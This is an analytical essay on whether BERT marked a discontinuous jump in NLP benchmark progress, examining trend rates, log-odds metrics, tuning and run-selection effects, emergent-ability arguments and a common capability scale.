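| April 2017 | Sentiment neuron | 91.8 | 1.4 | 13.3 | 2 | 11.3 |
| December 2017 | Sparse successor | 93.2 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| October 2018 | BERT, larger version | 94.9 | 1.9 | 10.9 | 10 | 0.9 |

BERT was almost exactly on trend. The largest departure from the trend came 18 months earlier with the sentiment neuron, which was also a pretrained language model. Measured in log-odds, however, BERT was 8 months ahead of the trend and the sentiment neuron was 15 months ahead. These figures are imprecise because the sampling margin on BERT's gain equals 8 to 10 months of progress.

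On SNLI, the size of the jump depends on where the trend begins. Accuracy rose quickly until September 2016 and then slowly. The best BERT-based system, SemBERT, scored 2.0 points higher than GPT. That gain equals 6 months of progress at the average rate since August 2015, but 32 months at the rate since September 2016. AI Impacts leaves the choice of starting date to the researcher's judgement.

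None of these steps comes close to AI Impacts' threshold of ten years, and none could have reached it in percentage points. At the earlier rate on SST-2, ten years of progress would be 19 points, but the score could rise only 6.8 points before reaching 100%. On MultiNLI, ten years of progress would be 84 points, but only 17.9 remained. A percentage that has risen quickly for a few years is too close to 100% for a ten-year jump. In log-odds, a ten-year jump on SST-2 was possible, but BERT would have needed an accuracy of about 99.2%.

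### Choices that create or hide a jump

BERT's share of the rise on MultiNLI depends heavily on the starting score. BERT contributed 28% of the rise measured from the untuned BiLSTM with GloVe that Wang and colleagues trained, but 62% measured from the best single network with GloVe, which scored 79.3%.

A gain can look smaller if an ensemble holds the earlier record. On MultiNLI, comparing GPT with an ensemble nearly halved its lead. Unpublished systems can have the same effect. On SQuAD, Devlin and colleagues' single network scored 1.3 F1 points higher than the best single entry on the leaderboard, but 6.0 points higher than the best published single entry.

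The choice of publication date matters most when the history is short. BERT's preprint appeared in October 2018 and its conference paper in June 2019. Using the conference date would turn BERT's 2.6-month lead on MultiNLI into a lag of more than 5 months.

As scores approach the human score, gains look small when measured in points but can look very large when measured as a share of the remaining gap. On MultiNLI, BERT closed 45% of that gap if the human score is 92.4, and 70% if it is 88.7, the figure for individual annotators. With the lower figure, RoBERTa's later gain was about 175% of the gap left after BERT.

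Random variation between training runs creates another problem, because researchers often publish the best of several runs. Wang and colleagues trained each GLUE baseline three times and kept the run with the best development score. Devlin and colleagues selected runs similarly for the larger BERT on small datasets. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of 3 runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87, and the best of 100 is 2.51. With a standard deviation of 2 points, going from 3 runs to 20 would raise the reported development score by about 2 points on average, with no improvement in the method. The test score would rise by less, since part of the selected run's advantage is luck on the development data.

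### How much tuning did each method get?

A method can also look better because its developers tried more settings, such as learning rates and layer sizes. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for each possible number of trials. If $P(V\le v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the expected best of $n$ trials is

$$\sum_v v\left[P(V\le v)^n-P(V<v)^n\right]$$

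Suppose three trials scored 84, 86 and 90. Their mean is 86.7, and the formula gives 88.0 for the best of two. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased low, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. Averaging the best score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 88.7.

Dodge and colleagues tested GloVe and ELMo on SST-2 in the kind of classification network that McCann and colleagues had used. GloVe gave the best expected score with less than two hours of computing time for tuning, frozen ELMo with between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo with ten days. After 50 trials each, GloVe reached 87.6% on the validation data and frozen ELMo 91.4%. ELMo's advantage took more computing time to appear partly because each training run took about four times as long as with GloVe.

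Published baselines may have received too little tuning. On SciTail, an entailment dataset based on science exams, Dodge and colleagues found that more tuning trials raised all four of the original systems well above their published scores. Part of GPT's 5.0-point gain on that dataset may therefore be due to undertuned baselines. By contrast, matching BiDAF's published SQuAD score by random search would take about 18 days of GPU time, a figure that its paper did not report.

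This makes it impossible to correct the 2018 scores for tuning. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a leading language-processing conference that year, and only 10% gave the number of trials or any measure of how scores varied. They also note that Devlin and colleagues reported no specific tuning budget for BERT.

### The debate over smooth and sudden progress

Some researchers saw a jump before BERT existed. Sebastian Ruder's essay *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, dated 8 July 2018 in The Gradient, three months before BERT, called the results of ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT a "step change". It compared them with the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, when a neural network did 41% better than its nearest competitor.

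The relative error reductions on language tasks were mostly smaller than 41%. ELMo and ULMFiT removed at most about a quarter of the errors on any task, and GPT came close to 41% only on Story Cloze. Ruder also put the earlier benefit of word vectors at two to three points, which makes the change in 2018 look more sudden. But in Kim's network, word2vec vectors updated during training added 4.5 points on SST-2 and 3.0 on SST-5.

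However, Ruder's claim was partly about which tools researchers would use. He predicted that within a year they would download pretrained language models instead of word vectors. The switch could be abrupt even if scores rose steadily, since a method becomes the obvious choice once it is slightly better and much easier to use.

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, debated a broader version of this question in 2021. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress on problems that many people are working on, and larger jumps where little effort has gone in. He attributed the sudden progress in computer Go partly to how little had been invested in it beforehand. The language benchmarks fit this pattern reasonably well. BERT was close to trend on SST-2, which researchers had worked on for five years, but made 38% fewer errors than GPT on SWAG, which was two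 months old.

Yudkowsky argues that earlier versions of a technology always exist, so finding them doesn't prove that its effects arrived gradually. For example, he says people may later describe GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT, as a forerunner of more powerful systems, even though it did not have a proportionate share of their effects. BERT had forerunners for every major ingredient, including the cloze test, fine-tuning and the transformer. By Yudkowsky's argument, that history alone can't show whether BERT was a jump, so the question has to be judged from the scores.

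AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that were each clearly larger than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. But it had deliberately looked for technologies likely to contain jumps, so jumps this large are probably less common in technology as a whole.

### Can the metric create the jump?

A related dispute concerns abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the choice of metric causes most of these apparent jumps. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer counts only if all $L$ tokens are right, accuracy is roughly $p^L$. With five tokens, raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases accuracy from 3% to 8%, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases accuracy from 33% to 59%. Both changes reduce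 the average number of wrong tokens by 0.5.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. Multiple-choice accuracy gives no credit for raising the probability of the right answer until it becomes the top choice.

Exact match didn't exaggerate BERT's gain on SQuAD. Compared with the previous best ensemble, BERT removed 10% of the errors by exact match and 18% by F1. Accuracy is more likely to have exaggerated the gain on RTE, where BERT scored 70.1%. The previous best score was 61.7%, and many systems did little better than guessing. On a two-label question, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.40 to 0.49 leaves the answer wrong, and another 0.02 makes it correct. The Brier score, which is the squared difference between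 the predicted probability and the outcome, would fall smoothly from 0.36 to 0.26 and then to 0.24. Researchers didn't publish the probabilities needed to calculate it for the early systems. But GPT almost matched BERT's score when Phang and colleagues trained it on another labelled task before RTE, so much of the ability was already within reach before BERT.

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases where scores from different random seeds form two separate groups, even on continuous metrics. Similarly, when the larger BERT was fine-tuned on small datasets, some runs failed outright while others worked well. An average over such runs can rise smoothly even though each run either succeeds or fails.

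### One scale for many benchmarks

Comparing jumps would be easier if all systems had a score on one common scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that a model with capability $C_m$ gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty $D_b$:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\bigl(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\bigr)$$

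Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function that word2vec uses, and $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Fitting the formula to all the scores at once makes it possible to compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

The formula makes capability on a single benchmark proportional to log-odds. BERT's log-odds gain of 0.35 over GPT on MultiNLI would therefore count as slightly more progress than the gain of 0.34 from adding ELMo and attention to the BiLSTM.

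Ho and colleagues also used the method to look for changes of pace, and found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. This 1.95-fold acceleration fell just short of their twofold threshold. Their test isn't very reliable on its own, since it detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none.

The scale doesn't go back to 2013. Its oldest benchmark, LAMBADA, dates from 2016, and the scale doesn't include GLUE, SNLI or SST. Ho and colleagues also leave out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks and avoid models heavily optimised for a single benchmark. These criteria would exclude most of the record holders before 2018. For example, BiDAF was built for SQuAD and the recursive tensor network for sentiment, and the two have no test in common.

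An extension to early 2018 looks feasible. The GLUE baselines, GPT and BERT all have scores on the same nine tasks, and HellaSwag, which is on Ho and colleagues' list, connects ELMo, GPT and BERT to later models. The connection is imperfect because filtering HellaSwag's wrong answers lowered BERT's score. The earlier systems were also fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples, whereas many later models get only a few or none.

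Extending the measurement back to 2013 would require new experiments. Researchers could train the tensor network, Kim's network, BiDAF and other early designs on a common set of tasks, using only the word vectors and tuning methods of the time. The results would show how well each method could perform across tasks, rather than the record its designers achieved on a single task.

A single capability number might also hide the differences that matter here. If one number were enough, GPT's gain over the BiLSTM with ELMo, divided by BERT's gain over GPT, should be the same on every benchmark. In log-odds, this ratio is 1.5 on MultiNLI and 0.2 on SST-2, so GPT was the larger step on MultiNLI and BERT was the larger step on SST-2. But Phang and colleagues submitted their own GPT to GLUE, and it scored 93.1% on SST-2 instead of 91.3%. With that score, the SST-2 ratio is 1.2, and GPT is the larger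 step on both tasks.
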